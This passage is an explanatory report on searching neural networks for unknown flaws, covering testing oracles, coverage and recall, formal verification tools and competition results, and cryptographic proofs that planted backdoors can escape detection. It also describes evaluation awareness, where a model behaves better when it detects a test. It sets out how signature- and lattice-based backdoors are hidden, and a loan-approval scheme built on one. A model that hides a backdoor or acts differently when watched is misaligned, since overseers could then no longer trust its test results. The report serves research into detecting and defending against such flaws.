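# Finding Unknown Vulnerabilities in Neural Networks and Judging How Many Were Missed

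## What counts as an unknown vulnerability, and why finding them is safety work

A neural network is a program whose behaviour comes mostly from numbers set during training, and only in small part from instructions a programmer wrote. These networks label photographs, help to drive cars and produce the replies of chat assistants. Developers test them before release, but users, researchers and attackers still find inputs on which they fail. An unknown vulnerability is a weakness of this kind that the people responsible for the network have not found. Software testers, mathematicians, statisticians and security researchers have all proposed ways to look for such weaknesses. With any of these methods, when a search finds nothing more, the network may have no further flaws or the search may have missed them.

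### Trained networks and their faults

The basic unit of a network is the artificial neuron, a small mathematical function. It multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the results together with a constant *b*, and passes the sum through a fixed non-linear function σ:

a = σ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

A common choice of σ leaves positive sums unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The result, *a*, is the neuron's activation. Neurons are arranged in layers. The first layer receives the input, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph, and each later layer receives the activations of the layer before it. The last layer gives the answer, perhaps one score for "dog" and one for "cat". During training, an algorithm runs many examples through the network, measures how far the answers are from the desired ones, and adjusts the weights slightly each time to reduce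 the error. After training, the weights normally stay fixed, while the activations vary with the input.

In a hand-written program, a reviewer can often trace a wrong result to a wrong line. A neural network's code is a series of multiplications and additions that looks the same whether the network is sound or flawed, because the difference is in the weights. A large language model has billions of weights, and a reviewer can't judge whether any one of them is right by looking at it alone. Byun, Rayadurgam and Heimdahl write in *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks* that an error can come from the training data, the definition of the model or the learning software. They consider such faults subtler than those in ordinary code because an algorithm learned the decision logic instead of a person writing it.

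They also distinguish the hidden fault from the visible failure, which is useful here too. A *vulnerability* is a weakness in a trained network that some input or situation can turn into a harmful or wrong output, whether or not anyone attacks it. A *failure* is one observed case in which the network does something it should not. One vulnerability can produce any number of failures, so a long list of failures may come from very few vulnerabilities. Similar-looking failures can also have unrelated causes. Byun and colleagues contrast a system that confuses a mule with a donkey, which look much alike, with one that confuses a donkey with a cat because somebody has subtly altered the image.

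### Two senses of "unknown"

Sometimes a tester knows what kind of failure to look for but not which inputs cause it. *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (2016) gives the example of an image classifier that labels a white dog as a cat with high confidence. The tester knows that the classifier might mistake a dog for a cat, but doesn't know that white dogs trigger the mistake, and the model's confidence score does not reveal this.

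At other times the tester has not thought of the behaviour at all. Suppose someone checks a language model's replies for false statements, insults and instructions for making weapons, but the model can tell a test from ordinary use and behaves better in the test. Every reply passes, and because the tester isn't checking for evaluation awareness (a model's recognition that someone is testing it), they record a clean result for a model that may behave quite differently in ordinary use. This is an unknown kind of failure. Once somebody describes the behaviour, it becomes a known kind of failure that later testers can look for, although they still have to find the inputs that cause it.

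The phrase "unknown unknown" blurs the two. The 2016 paper applies it to confident errors such as the white dog. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), an introduction to measuring uncertainty in neural networks, reserves it for cases in which the model lacks knowledge and has no sign of the gap. The book adds that there may be infinitely many classes of object a model has never encountered, so nobody can list them all. Both definitions concern gaps in the model's knowledge, but gaps in the tester's knowledge matter more for judging a search. A computer can generate millions of inputs and check each one for a failure the tester can name, but if the tester can't name the failure, the search may produce it and record it as a pass.

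### The oracle problem

In testing, an *oracle* is the means of deciding whether an output counts as a failure. ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence; Security Testing of AI* (2024), a technical report from one of the European Union's recognised standards bodies, defines it as a mechanism for determining whether a test case has passed, which involves comparing the actual output with the expected one. A tester can work out the expected output of a pocket calculator, but often can't do so for a neural network. If a simple rule gave the right label for every photograph, there would be little reason to train a network to label them.

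In practice, the labels in a data set usually serve as the oracle. Seca (2021), in *A Review on Oracle Issues in Machine Learning*, points out that the data do not always represent the problem correctly, and *Oracle Issues in Machine Learning and Where to Find Them* notes that nothing guarantees that the "ground truth" is true. A wrong label makes a correct answer look like a failure and hides a wrong answer that matches it.

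ETSI describes two ways to test a system without labels. In differential testing, the tester gives the same input to a second system that does the same job and treats disagreement as a sign of a fault. In metamorphic testing, the tester checks a relation between outputs. For example, a tester who does not know the sine of *x* can still check that sin *x* equals sin(*x* + 2π), and one who does not know what a photograph shows can check that rotating it slightly leaves the label unchanged. Both methods can miss faults. A network that gives the same wrong label to both versions of the photograph passes the metamorphic check. ETSI warns that undiscovered errors in the reference system lead to wrong verdicts in differential testing. Two networks can also agree because they share a flaw. ETSI notes elsewhere that inputs crafted to fool one network often fool others with a different design and different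 training data.

Failures are harder to recognise in language models because the output is free text, and whether it is harmful may depend on who is asking and why. Developers often use a second language model as the judge, which adds the judge's own errors. A clean test result therefore means only that the tests produced no failure the oracle could recognise.

### Four things that coverage can count

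Testers often give a figure for coverage, the share of possible failures that a search has examined. The figure means little unless readers know what the testers counted.

Some measures count parts of the network. Neuron coverage, for example, is the share of neurons that a set of tests activates. It is appealing because anyone can count the neurons. But Byun and colleagues ask what it means for a neuron to be covered and what a tester should do about one that is not. ETSI advises against relying on such measures alone.

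Others count inputs. Here the total is calculable and hopelessly large. Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues (2024), in *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*, work out that GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, could receive about 10⁹⁴ different strings of only 20 tokens (the word fragments that such models read). There are about 10²⁴⁰ greyscale images of ten by ten pixels. The observable universe contains an estimated 10⁸⁰ particles. Any test set is a vanishing share of such totals, so testers have to group inputs that resemble each other. Byun and colleagues use a second learned model to compress each image to *d* numbers, cut the range of each number into *k* sections, and count how many of the resulting cells the tests reach:

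coverage = cells reached / kᵈ

With *d* = 2 and *k* = 10 there are 100 cells, and a test set that reaches 80 of them scores 80 per cent. Each cell still contains an enormous number of possible images, and a correct answer on one does not guarantee correct answers on the others.

A third meaning of coverage is the share of all kinds of failure that a search has looked for. An auditor who tests for all fifteen harms on a list has covered the list completely, but the share of all kinds of failure that the list includes depends on behaviours that nobody has thought of yet.

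Coverage can also refer to probability, with each input weighted by how often it occurs in real use. Accuracy on a test set, for example, estimates the chance that the network will answer correctly in use, provided that the test set resembles the inputs the network will receive. Nobody knows the true distribution of those inputs. High coverage of probability also still allows many failures. A service that answers 100 million requests a day and fails on one in a million fails about 100 times a day. Attackers can cause more failures than this rate predicts, because they do not pick their inputs at random.

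What a safety decision needs is a different quantity, *recall*:

recall = flaws found / flaws that exist

Recall is the share of a model's flaws that an audit finds. An audit that finds twelve flaws has a recall of 80 per cent if the model has fifteen, but 1 per cent if it has 1,200. The auditors' notes look the same in both cases, and finding more flaws doesn't reveal the total. Because nobody has a full list of a real model's flaws, auditors cannot compute recall for it. Experimenters can compute recall only for flaws they planted themselves.

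### How the search became safety work

*Machine Learning Testing* (Zhang, Harman and colleagues, 2019) surveyed 144 papers on testing learned systems, covering properties such as correctness, robustness and fairness and uses such as autonomous driving and machine translation. Security specialists study the same flaws, but they test for them by imagining an adversary. ETSI's report on security testing treats safety as part of the same problem, because a lack of robustness can let an attacker in and can also endanger the system's surroundings. An attack can also create a safety problem by disabling a safety measure. ETSI also tells testers to make sure that a system has not been built to recognise the test inputs and pass by departing from its normal operation, an early concern related to evaluation awareness.

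Standards bodies have since turned this into formal requirements. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) became a European Standard in December 2025, and national bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt it and withdraw any conflicting standards. It has 13 principles, which ETSI (2026) spreads over the life of a system from design to disposal; the ninth calls for "appropriate testing and evaluation". Internationally, ISO/IEC's *Testing of AI — Part 2* (2025) applies an existing series of software-testing standards to AI and bases the choice of tests on a system's risks. A draft third part, ISO/IEC's *Testing of AI* (2026), covers verification and validation, including formal methods. ISO/IEC's *Testing of AI — Part 7* is a separate project on red teaming, the deliberate search for inputs or situations that make a system fail. In April 2026 Singapore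 proposed another part, on benchmarking and red teaming for generative AI, according to MLex's *Singapore proposes global standard for generative-AI testing* (2026). Standards of this kind can make tests repeatable and comparable, but they cannot provide the total number of vulnerabilities in a system, which is needed to calculate what share the tests found.

For the most capable language models, the search now matters more than a quality check. Developers audit a model for hidden or unintended behaviour before release and use the result in a safety case, a written argument that the release is acceptably safe. "We looked for dangerous behaviour and found none" is then a premise of the argument, and its strength depends on how likely the search was to find such behaviour if it existed. Outsiders have begun to examine these arguments. For example, the evaluation group METR has examined a risk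 report by the AI company Anthropic.

Outside researchers also find flaws after release, but their findings do not always reach the people who could act on them. In *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, Longpre and Appel (2025) describe researchers who stay silent because they lack legal protection, or who tell only one developer about a flaw that affects several. The paper proposes a standard report form, legal wording that protects good-faith research, rewards for reporting flaws, and a centre that passes each report to every affected company.

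The AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 standard requires independent evaluators to publish a disclosure policy, and the nonprofit evaluator Transluce issued its own in August 2026. Its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* separates security vulnerabilities, which malicious people could exploit and which have a feasible technical fix, from behavioural flaws such as sycophancy, manipulation and deception. This report counts both as vulnerabilities. For a security vulnerability in a public system, Transluce generally tells the developer first and goes public within 60 days. For behavioural flaws it decides case by case, partly because some are unsolved scientific problems that no developer could fix in two months. It may withhold some attack inputs so that it can test a fix later, and confidentiality agreements may also restrict what it discloses. The public record therefore omits some flaws that have been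 found, as well as those that nobody has found yet.

### The open problem

Reuel and colleagues list as an open problem how to determine whether an evaluation "has identified all, if not most, of the vulnerabilities of a system". They consider the problem most acute for tests that only observe behaviour. When a model does not show a behaviour in a test, it may be incapable of it, or the test may have failed to bring it out, for instance because a different wording of the prompt would have worked. Such tests can therefore set only a lower bound on the harm a model might do. The European Union's AI Act already requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate them, including through adversarial testing, but Reuel and colleagues found little technical clarity on how to do that comprehensively.

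They suggest two ways forward, with reservations about each. Researchers could study a model's internal workings as well as its behaviour, though in 2024 such methods were still largely untested in practice, and any interpretation simplifies the system it describes. Researchers could also build small models with a known property and test whether an evaluation detects it, but this would probably not help with properties that only the most capable models have.

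There are five kinds of evidence about how much a search misses. Proofs give certainty, but only about specified inputs and outputs, and a few show that certain planted flaws are impossible to detect. Experiments with planted flaws let researchers calculate recall, the share of flaws found, though planted flaws may be easier or harder to find than natural ones. Searches on real models find natural failures, but there is no complete list to score them against. Statistical methods estimate the chance of failures that no test has yet produced, using assumptions about how rare failures relate to common ones. Finally, investigators can compare a model's behaviour in use with what testers reported before release.

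## Proofs that a network behaves correctly on a specified set of inputs

A test shows what a network does on the inputs somebody tried. Formal verification aims to prove something about every input in a set, including inputs that nobody will ever run. The tester supplies a network *f*, a set *X* of inputs and a set *Y* of acceptable outputs, and a verification tool tries to establish that

for every x in X, f(x) is in Y

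This is a verification query. *DeepGalaxy* (Xie and Zhang, 2022) expresses it as a precondition on the input and a postcondition that may involve both the input and the output. A verification tool looks for a counterexample, an *x* in *X* whose output falls outside *Y*. It may find one, prove that none exists, or run out of time. A tool is sound if its answers are always right, and complete if it always reaches an answer given enough time.

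The most common queries are about local robustness. Here *X* contains every input that differs from a chosen input x₀ by at most δ in each coordinate, and *Y* contains the outputs that give the same label as x₀. Even if each pixel of a 28-by-28 greyscale image can only stay the same or become one step lighter or darker, *X* contains up to 3⁷⁸⁴ (about 10³⁷⁴) images, and one proof can cover them all.

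### Three techniques on one small network

The difficulty comes from the non-linear step in each neuron. In the networks that verification tools handle best, this step is the one that replaces negative sums with zero, known as the ReLU: ReLU(z) = max(0, z). Consider a network with one input and two such neurons:

y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

Suppose *x* lies in [−1, 1] and we want to prove that *y* is at most 1.5. A person can see that *y* is the absolute value of *x*, so it never exceeds 1, but a tool has to derive a bound mechanically.

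One way is to split the problem into cases. A ReLU is either active, and passes its sum through, or inactive, and outputs zero. Once the tool fixes which, the neuron is linear. Two neurons give four cases:

- If only the first neuron is active, then x ≥ 0 and y = x, so y ≤ 1.
- If only the second is active, then x ≤ 0 and y = −x, so again y ≤ 1.
- If both are active, or both inactive, then x = 0 and y = 0.

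No case allows *y* to exceed 1.5, which proves the property. Each case is a set of linear equations and inequalities, and the simplex method, a standard algorithm, can check whether it has a solution. But *n* neurons give 2ⁿ cases, which is about 10⁹⁰ for 300 neurons.

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) extended the simplex method to avoid most of these splits. The algorithm gives each neuron two variables, one for its input sum and one for its output, and temporarily allows output values that don't match the inputs. It assigns every variable a provisional value, then repairs one violation at a time.

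Their worked example uses the equations of the small network above to look for an *x* in [0, 1] that gives a *y* in [0.5, 1]. All variables start at 0, so *y* is too small and the algorithm raises it to 0.5. The first neuron must then output 0.5, but its incoming sum is still 0, which violates the ReLU constraint. The algorithm raises the sum to 0.5, which forces *x* to 0.5 and the second neuron's sum to −0.5. The second neuron's output is 0, as the ReLU requires for a negative sum, so *x* = 0.5 is a solution, found without splitting.

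On harder problems, Reluplex splits a neuron into its two cases only after repairing it five times. It also keeps an upper and a lower limit for every variable, and if these show that a neuron's sum is always positive, it doesn't need to split that neuron. Katz and colleagues often found that splitting about a tenth of the neurons determined which case applied to each of the others.

Some hard cases will always remain. Katz and colleagues prove that answering such queries is NP-complete, by showing how to turn any logical formula of a well-known hard type into a ReLU network. For a clause such as "A or B or C", with 1 for true and 0 for false, they compute

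1 − max(0, 1 − (A + B + C))

which is 1 if at least one of the three is true and 0 otherwise. Adding up the clauses and asking whether the total can equal the number of clauses is the same as asking whether the formula has a solution. So unless P = NP, every complete verifier will take impractically long on some networks. Somebody who wanted to hide a flaw could build such a network on purpose, and cryptographers have designed backdoors that no efficient procedure can detect. Checking a counterexample is easy by comparison, because it takes one run of the network.

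Bound propagation gives up some precision for speed. It passes a range of values through the network, layer by layer. In the small network, if *x* is in [−1, 1], both neurons' incoming sums are in [−1, 1] and their outputs are in [0, 1], so *y* is in [0, 2]. The bound *y* ≤ 2 is true but too loose to prove *y* ≤ 1.5, because the calculation allows both neurons to output 1 at once, although one needs *x* = 1 and the other *x* = −1.

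A sharper version keeps *x* in the formulas by enclosing each ReLU between straight lines. For *z* in [−1, 1], ReLU(z) never exceeds (z + 1)/2, so

y ≤ (x + 1)/2 + (−x + 1)/2 = 1

Here the two *x* terms cancel and the bound is exact. In a deep network, the gaps between the lines and the true functions usually accumulate and make the final bound loose. A property may therefore hold even when bound propagation alone fails to prove it.

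Branch-and-bound splits the problem into parts and computes bounds on each. Interval bounds failed on the whole range of *x*, so the tool cuts the range at x = 0. For *x* in [0, 1], the first neuron's output lies in [0, 1] and the second neuron outputs 0, so y ≤ 1. The other half gives y ≤ 1 in the same way, so the property holds on all of *X*. If the bounds had failed on one half, the tool would have cut that half again and continued until it found a proof or a counterexample, or ran out of time. Cutting the input range works well when a network has few inputs. Image networks have thousands, so tools for them often split neurons into active and inactive cases instead.

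### The ACAS Xu networks

Katz and colleagues tried Reluplex on prototype networks for ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft on how to avoid collisions. Its developers had stored the advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, and explored replacing the table with 45 small networks that fit in 3 megabytes. Each network has 300 ReLUs and takes in the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds. It then scores five pieces of advice: "clear of conflict", or a weak or strong turn left or right. Earlier certification work had used 1.5 million simulated encounters, which left everything between the simulated points unchecked.

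The researchers wrote ten properties. One was that a network never advises "clear of conflict" in certain situations where the other aircraft is directly ahead. Some properties applied to most of the networks and others to only one, so there were 171 queries in total. Reluplex proved 130 of them, found counterexamples to 36 and ran out of time on 5. Reluplex was slow, taking about 110 hours of computing on one property over the 41 networks for which it succeeded.

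Of the 36 counterexamples, 35 violated the same property, that "clear of conflict" never gets the worst score when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. Later examination found that the networks' behaviour was acceptable and the property needed correcting. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice, even if that was to turn. In the remaining counterexample, a network's output differed from the original table. Simulations had already shown the same discrepancy, and the plan was to retrain the network.

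Katz and colleagues also checked local robustness around five arbitrary points on one network. For one point, they used Reluplex to find that a change of 0.05 in the inputs could alter the network's advice, and to prove that a change of 0.025 could not. Testing sampled inputs can find a change that alters the advice, but it cannot prove that no such change exists within a given range.

### The 2026 competition

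Verification tools have improved a great deal since then. Their developers compare them at an annual competition, most recently described in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026). The ACAS Xu benchmark now has 186 queries, and three tools solved all of them within the limit of 116 seconds per query.

The main track had 24 benchmarks, with 3,373 queries about 467 networks. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds with branch-and-bound and runs on graphics processors. It solved 3,164 queries (94 per cent), with proofs for 1,982 and counterexamples for 1,182. Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with the AI coding assistant Claude Code, came second with 3,108. The table gives the winner's results on six benchmarks.

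| Benchmark | Parameters per network | Queries | Proofs | Counterexamples | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence filters (safeNLP) | about 4,000 | 1,080 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| ACAS Xu | about 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9–1.8 million | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
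| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The 94 per cent figure depends heavily on this mix. Almost a third of the queries concern the tiny sentence filters, and without them the winner's share falls to 91 per cent. Network size is also a poor guide to difficulty. α,β-CROWN handled the largest network easily, but some of that network's 18 queries allow changes to only a single pixel. It solved 38 of 60 queries on a benchmark of six image classifiers, where the benchmark's designer had deliberately included queries that α,β-CROWN had failed to solve in 1,000 seconds.

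One entrant, SuperSimple, resolved 1,551 queries, or 46 per cent, without advanced methods. It runs a standard attack, which follows the network's gradients towards a wrong answer, and then tries bound propagation with no splitting.

SuperSimple did much worse on SoundnessBench, a set of 60 queries in which the designers deliberately hid counterexamples that gradient attacks struggle to find. Its attack found none of them, while α,β-CROWN found 45 and Vibecheck found 39. Natural flaws may be easier to find, but anyone who ran only SuperSimple's attack would have missed the counterexamples in at least 45 queries.

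### Wrong answers from verifiers

Verifiers can have bugs too. In the main track, five of the thirteen tools gave no answers that the organisers marked as wrong. Of the rest, the winner had 1, CORA 1, SobolBox 2, ACT 10, SuperSimple 14, nnenum 58, NeuralSAT 94 and Agate 955. These totals also include cases where a tool reported a violation without supplying a valid counterexample, meaning an input that demonstrates the violation. Agate's developer found a last-minute bug in the code that writes out counterexamples, so most of its 955 errors are not false proofs.

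The totals may also miss some false proofs. The organisers can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but they usually have no independent way to check a claimed proof, so they accept it unless another tool produces a valid counterexample. For example, on the small vision transformers, ACT received credit for proving all 200 queries, while the overall winner proved 123. The competition did not confirm ACT's proofs. No other tool refuted them, but the benchmark's designers had removed most images with a known counterexample, and they warn that the benchmark may therefore fail to expose unsound tools.

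SobolBox samples inputs, searches around the ones that give the most extreme outputs, and reports that a property holds if all the outputs it found stay within the limits. Its developer describes these reports as high-confidence but unsound. The competition counted 204 of these reports as solved problems.

A benchmark with known answers avoids this problem. Edoardo Manino of the University of Manchester generated 100 random logical formulas, half with a solution and half without, and encoded them as ReLU networks, much as Katz and colleagues did in their NP-completeness proof. Four tools answered all 100 correctly.

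Rounding can make even a correct algorithm give wrong answers. A proof usually treats the network as a function on real numbers, but computers store numbers with limited precision. In standard 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 16,777,216 + 1 gives 16,777,216. Solvers of Reluplex's type normally use exact fractions, but these would have been too slow for the millions of steps a large network can require. Katz and colleagues instead used floating-point numbers, measured the accumulated error every 5,000 steps, and rebuilt the equations from the originals if the error exceeded one in a million. They say this raises confidence in the results but doesn't guarantee soundness.

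Rounding also makes it harder to judge which tool is right when two disagree. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that broke the stated conditions by a small margin, so one tool could prove a property, another could "refute" it, and both could count as correct. In 2026 the input had to meet the conditions exactly. If the output violated the property only when an allowance of 0.0001 was applied, the tool still got its points, but the organisers did not use the result to mark another tool's proof as wrong. They add that their own reference run of the network is also subject to rounding, so the answer in cases very close to the boundary depends on the software.

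Xie and Zhang built DeepGalaxy to look for verifier bugs automatically. It starts with a network and a property, changes one or the other at random, and gives the result to several verifiers. For example, it might shuffle a neuron's weights or widen the permitted change to an image from 0.1 to 0.15. If one verifier disagrees with the others or crashes, DeepGalaxy reports a possible bug. Like other differential testing, it can miss a bug that all the verifiers share.

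Xie and Zhang started from one small network that reads handwritten digits, and tested three verifiers: Marabou (the successor to Reluplex), ERAN and Neurify. They found two bugs in Marabou, two in ERAN and one in Neurify. Developers confirmed both ERAN bugs and fixed one. Xie and Zhang do not separate crashes from wrong verdicts, so the experiment shows that leading verifiers had bugs but not how often they produced false proofs.

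A stronger remedy would be for each verifier to output a proof that a small, trusted program can check. Ladner and colleagues name this as a long-term goal for the competition. A related weakness is that verifiers often analyse an exported copy of a network, which may not behave exactly like the original. *TorchLean* (2026) addresses this by defining the network once in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, and using that definition both to run the network and to calculate bounds on it.

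### What a correct proof leaves open

If the verifier is correct, a proof rules out every violation of the specified property on the inputs in *X*. It gives no assurance about any other property unless that property follows from the proved one. Verification can therefore reveal unknown inputs that violate a specified property, as it did in the ACAS Xu networks, but not an unknown kind of failure.

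Even in a well-studied system, the written properties can fall far short of ensuring safe behaviour. The ACAS Xu properties specify which advice is acceptable in certain situations. None of them covers whether aircraft following the advice will avoid each other, which Katz and colleagues left to later work. Local robustness is weaker still because, like a metamorphic check, it lets a consistently wrong label pass.

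Researchers have tried to narrow the gap by writing richer properties. One kind relates two runs of a network, which can cover far more than the neighbourhood of one input. The format that most competition tools read could not describe such relations until a new version, VNN-LIB 2.0, came out in 2026. Katz and colleagues had already tried to prove one in 2017, that any two inputs within δ of each other give outputs within ε. They placed two copies of the network side by side, which doubled the number of neurons, and no longer restricted the inputs to a small region. They succeeded only for small networks.

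The 2026 tools could handle more relational properties, but someone still has to decide whether a richer property is the right one. One new benchmark had 50 queries on whether ACAS Xu networks are monotonic, meaning that an output always moves in the same direction as an input grows. Four tools found counterexamples to all 50. These are faults only if the networks should be monotonic there, and a similar question applies to the property that failed on 35 networks in 2017.

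Many important properties are hard to state as conditions on numbers, so some benchmarks use a second network to state them. In one benchmark, a network generates a picture of the road, and the property to prove is that a vehicle appears in it at about a requested distance. No formula gives the distance from the pixels, so the designers attached a second network that estimates it and required the estimate to match the request. A proof then shows that the estimate matches, but the vehicle may still appear at the wrong distance in pictures where the estimate is wrong.

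The sentence filters have a similar problem on the input side. They are small networks that recognise, for instance, when a user asks whether a chatbot is human. The designers take a sentence, make variants with typos, changed words or new phrasing, and use a language model to turn each variant into a list of 30 numbers. *X* is the smallest box containing all these points, and the filter should recognise every point in it. The winner proved this for 418 boxes and found counterexamples in 662. But a point inside a box may not correspond to any sentence, so some counterexamples may never occur in use. A rewording the designers did not generate may also fall outside the box, where the proof does not apply.

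Slides from the Topos Institute (2025) list three proofs needed to show that a system behaves safely in its environment: one about the environment, one about the network, and one that the network's numbers correspond to the situations they represent. Verification tools address only the network. The slides propose interactive proof software for the environment, but they mark the correspondence with question marks and describe it as a missing link.

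### Small transformers

Transformers, the design behind current language models, are harder to verify than plain ReLU networks. A transformer splits its input into pieces, and its attention heads compute how much each piece influences the others by multiplying activations by other activations and rescaling the results. A verifier therefore has to bound products of uncertain quantities as well as ReLUs. The two vision transformers in the competition are very small, with two or three layers, and classify only about 60 per cent of ordinary test images correctly. They use a simplified form of normalisation to make verification easier, and each query lets every pixel change by at most 1/255 of its range. The overall winner still left 77 of the 200 queries unsolved.

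*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) tries to prove statements about a transformer's internal workings, so that a finding about an attention head on one sentence extends to a neighbourhood of inputs. Such proofs could in principle cover behaviour that no property of the final output describes, but someone has to state the finding first. The experiments compared two heads in BERT-tiny, a very small language model, using three sets of five paraphrases. When *X* was an ordinary ball of radius 0.002 around the input, the bounds for both heads reached their limits, so the heads looked identical. The bounds did distinguish the heads when *X* was shaped to fit the paraphrases. For transformers, whether a proof is informative can therefore depend on the choice of *X*.

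*BlockCert* (2025) works with larger language models by replacing each block of layers with an extracted version and bounding how far the new model can drift from the original. If replacing block *i* introduces an error of at most εᵢ, and block *j* can magnify a difference by at most Lⱼ, the total error is at most

ε₀L₁L₂…Lₙ₋₁ + ε₁L₂…Lₙ₋₁ + … + εₙ₋₁

for a model with *n* blocks. The bound can grow quickly. If each block can double a difference, an error of 0.001 in the first of eleven blocks may reach about 1 by the end. Lean has checked the theorem, but the errors that go into it come from measurements on recorded prompts, and for real models the researchers cannot yet prove limits on the magnification for every input. They expressly claim no formal guarantee for all possible inputs of a real language model.

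Faster tools alone would not extend these proofs to harmful replies from a chatbot. The tester would also have to define *Y* with a judging model, as the road-picture benchmark does with distance, and any mistakes that model made would carry over to the proof.

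## Proofs that some planted flaws cannot be detected

A backdoor is a planted flaw that makes a network misbehave only when a particular trigger is present. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that some backdoors escape every efficient test, including tests that nobody has invented yet.

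Their example is a bank that pays an outside company to train a network to decide on loans. The bank tests the network on data it has held back and finds it accurate. But the company has kept a secret key that lets it alter a few details of any application, such as the last digits of the amount requested, so that the network approves the loan. The company can then sell this service to applicants.

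### What "undetectable" means

The definition compares an honest training procedure, which produces a clean network *h*, with a dishonest one, which produces a tampered network *h′* and a key. A detector *A* examines a network and outputs 1 if it judges that somebody has tampered with it. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every efficient *A*, the difference

|Pr[A(h′) = 1] − Pr[A(h) = 1]|

is negligible. "Efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*, a number that sets the level of security. "Negligible" means that the difference shrinks faster than one divided by any power of *n*. So a detector that raises the alarm on 30 per cent of tampered networks must also raise it on almost exactly 30 per cent of clean ones, and its alarms carry no information.

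This definition concerns tampering, not failures in general. A clean network may also fail on many inputs, so a tester who lists a network's failures can't tell from them whether anyone has planted a backdoor.

### Hiding a backdoor from queries and from inspection

The first result covers detectors with black-box access, which can only submit inputs and read outputs. It applies to any classifier and assumes only that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. The construction uses digital signatures, which anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can feasibly produce. The tampered network behaves exactly like the original unless the input contains a valid signature. A tester who found an input on which the two networks differ would therefore have forged a signature, so no feasible number of tests is enough to find one.

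Reading the weights does not help anyone find such an input either, but it may reveal that the network contains a signature check, which would itself be suspicious. The second result removes this weakness, but only for a narrow class of networks, which have a single hidden layer with fixed random weights and train only the output layer. The dishonest company uses the right algorithm and data, and tampers only with the random numbers, hiding a pattern in them. Somebody with the key can use this pattern to reverse the network's answer by changing the input slightly.

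Goldwasser and colleagues prove that this backdoor is undetectable even with white-box access, assuming that certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, are hard to solve. Cryptographers build codes on the same assumption. A detector would have to tell the patterned numbers from truly random ones, and any efficient way of doing that would also solve the lattice problems. A second version, for networks of ReLU neurons, relies on the difficulty of finding a hidden group of points that are all connected to each other in a random graph. Nobody has proved either assumption, and a fast enough algorithm for the underlying problem would remove the guarantee.

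The white-box result also limits formal verification of robustness, which means proving that no small change to a given input alters the network's answer. Any efficient, sound verifier must almost always fail on networks of this kind, even on clean ones that are robust, if the changes it considers are large enough to include the backdoor's. A sound verifier can never succeed on a tampered network, where such a change exists. If it often succeeded on clean ones, its success rate would expose the tampering, which the theorem rules out.

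### Deeper networks

The white-box proofs from 2022 covered networks with no more than one hidden layer. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) extended the idea to deep networks that meet three conditions. The first layer must be random and fixed, and must compress *n* input numbers into *m* numbers, where *m* is smaller than *n*. The later layers must neither magnify nor shrink differences between their inputs too much. The network's inputs must be whole numbers within a limited range.

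Under these conditions, even a detector with unlimited computing power does little better than guessing. Its advantage, the difference in the formula above, is at most about √(m/n), ignoring constant and logarithmic factors. If the first layer compresses 10,000 numbers into 100, this bound is 0.1. A detector shown a clean or a tampered network with equal probability would then be right at most about 55 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

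Even unlimited computing power does not help detect the backdoor, because clean networks have the same flaw. The backdoor lets its owner turn any input into a very different one that the network treats as almost identical. Such pairs also exist for clean networks of this type, but under standard cryptographic assumptions nobody can find one efficiently without the key. A clean network can therefore have failures that no feasible search will find. The harm they could do depends on how the network is used. A network that sorts photographs is supposed to treat many different pictures of boots alike, but the same behaviour could make a security system miss a threat.

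Bogdanov and colleagues also point out a weakness in the lattice-based backdoor of 2022. Anyone without the key can efficiently find small changes to an input that work even better than the planted ones. A tester still cannot detect the tampering, but the key gives its owner little advantage over others.

Most networks in use have a trained first layer rather than a random, fixed one. Nobody can exactly describe the distribution of weights that training produces, so it is unclear what a tampered network should be compared with. In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) add random noise to the weights of an ordinary image classifier and use the noisy version as the clean reference. They prove that no efficient detector can distinguish their backdoored classifiers from this reference, again under a cryptographic assumption. They argue that a fair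 detector must accept the noisy version because, under a mild condition, it gives the same labels as the original. But the proof does not cover comparison with the original weights, and a cautious buyer might reject any network with unexplained noise in it.

### Judging one input at a time

A defender may not need to decide whether a network has a backdoor. It may be enough to recognise a trigger when one arrives. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, studied this easier task at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), an AI safety research organisation. They describe it as a game about functions that answer 0 or 1:

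1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and a clean function *f* from a class *F*.
2. Chance picks one input, x\*, from that distribution to be the trigger.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f\* from the same class. It must differ from *f* on x\*, but on no more than a share ε of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either *f* with a random input or f\* with the trigger, and must decide which.

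The class *F* is ε-defendable with confidence 1 − δ if some strategy wins with at least that probability against every attacker, including attackers who know the strategy. The trigger must be random because if attackers chose it, they could take two functions that differ on one input and call either one the original, and the defender would have no way to tell which had been altered.

With unlimited computing power, the defender's best possible confidence is

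max(1/2, 1 − c·d·ε)

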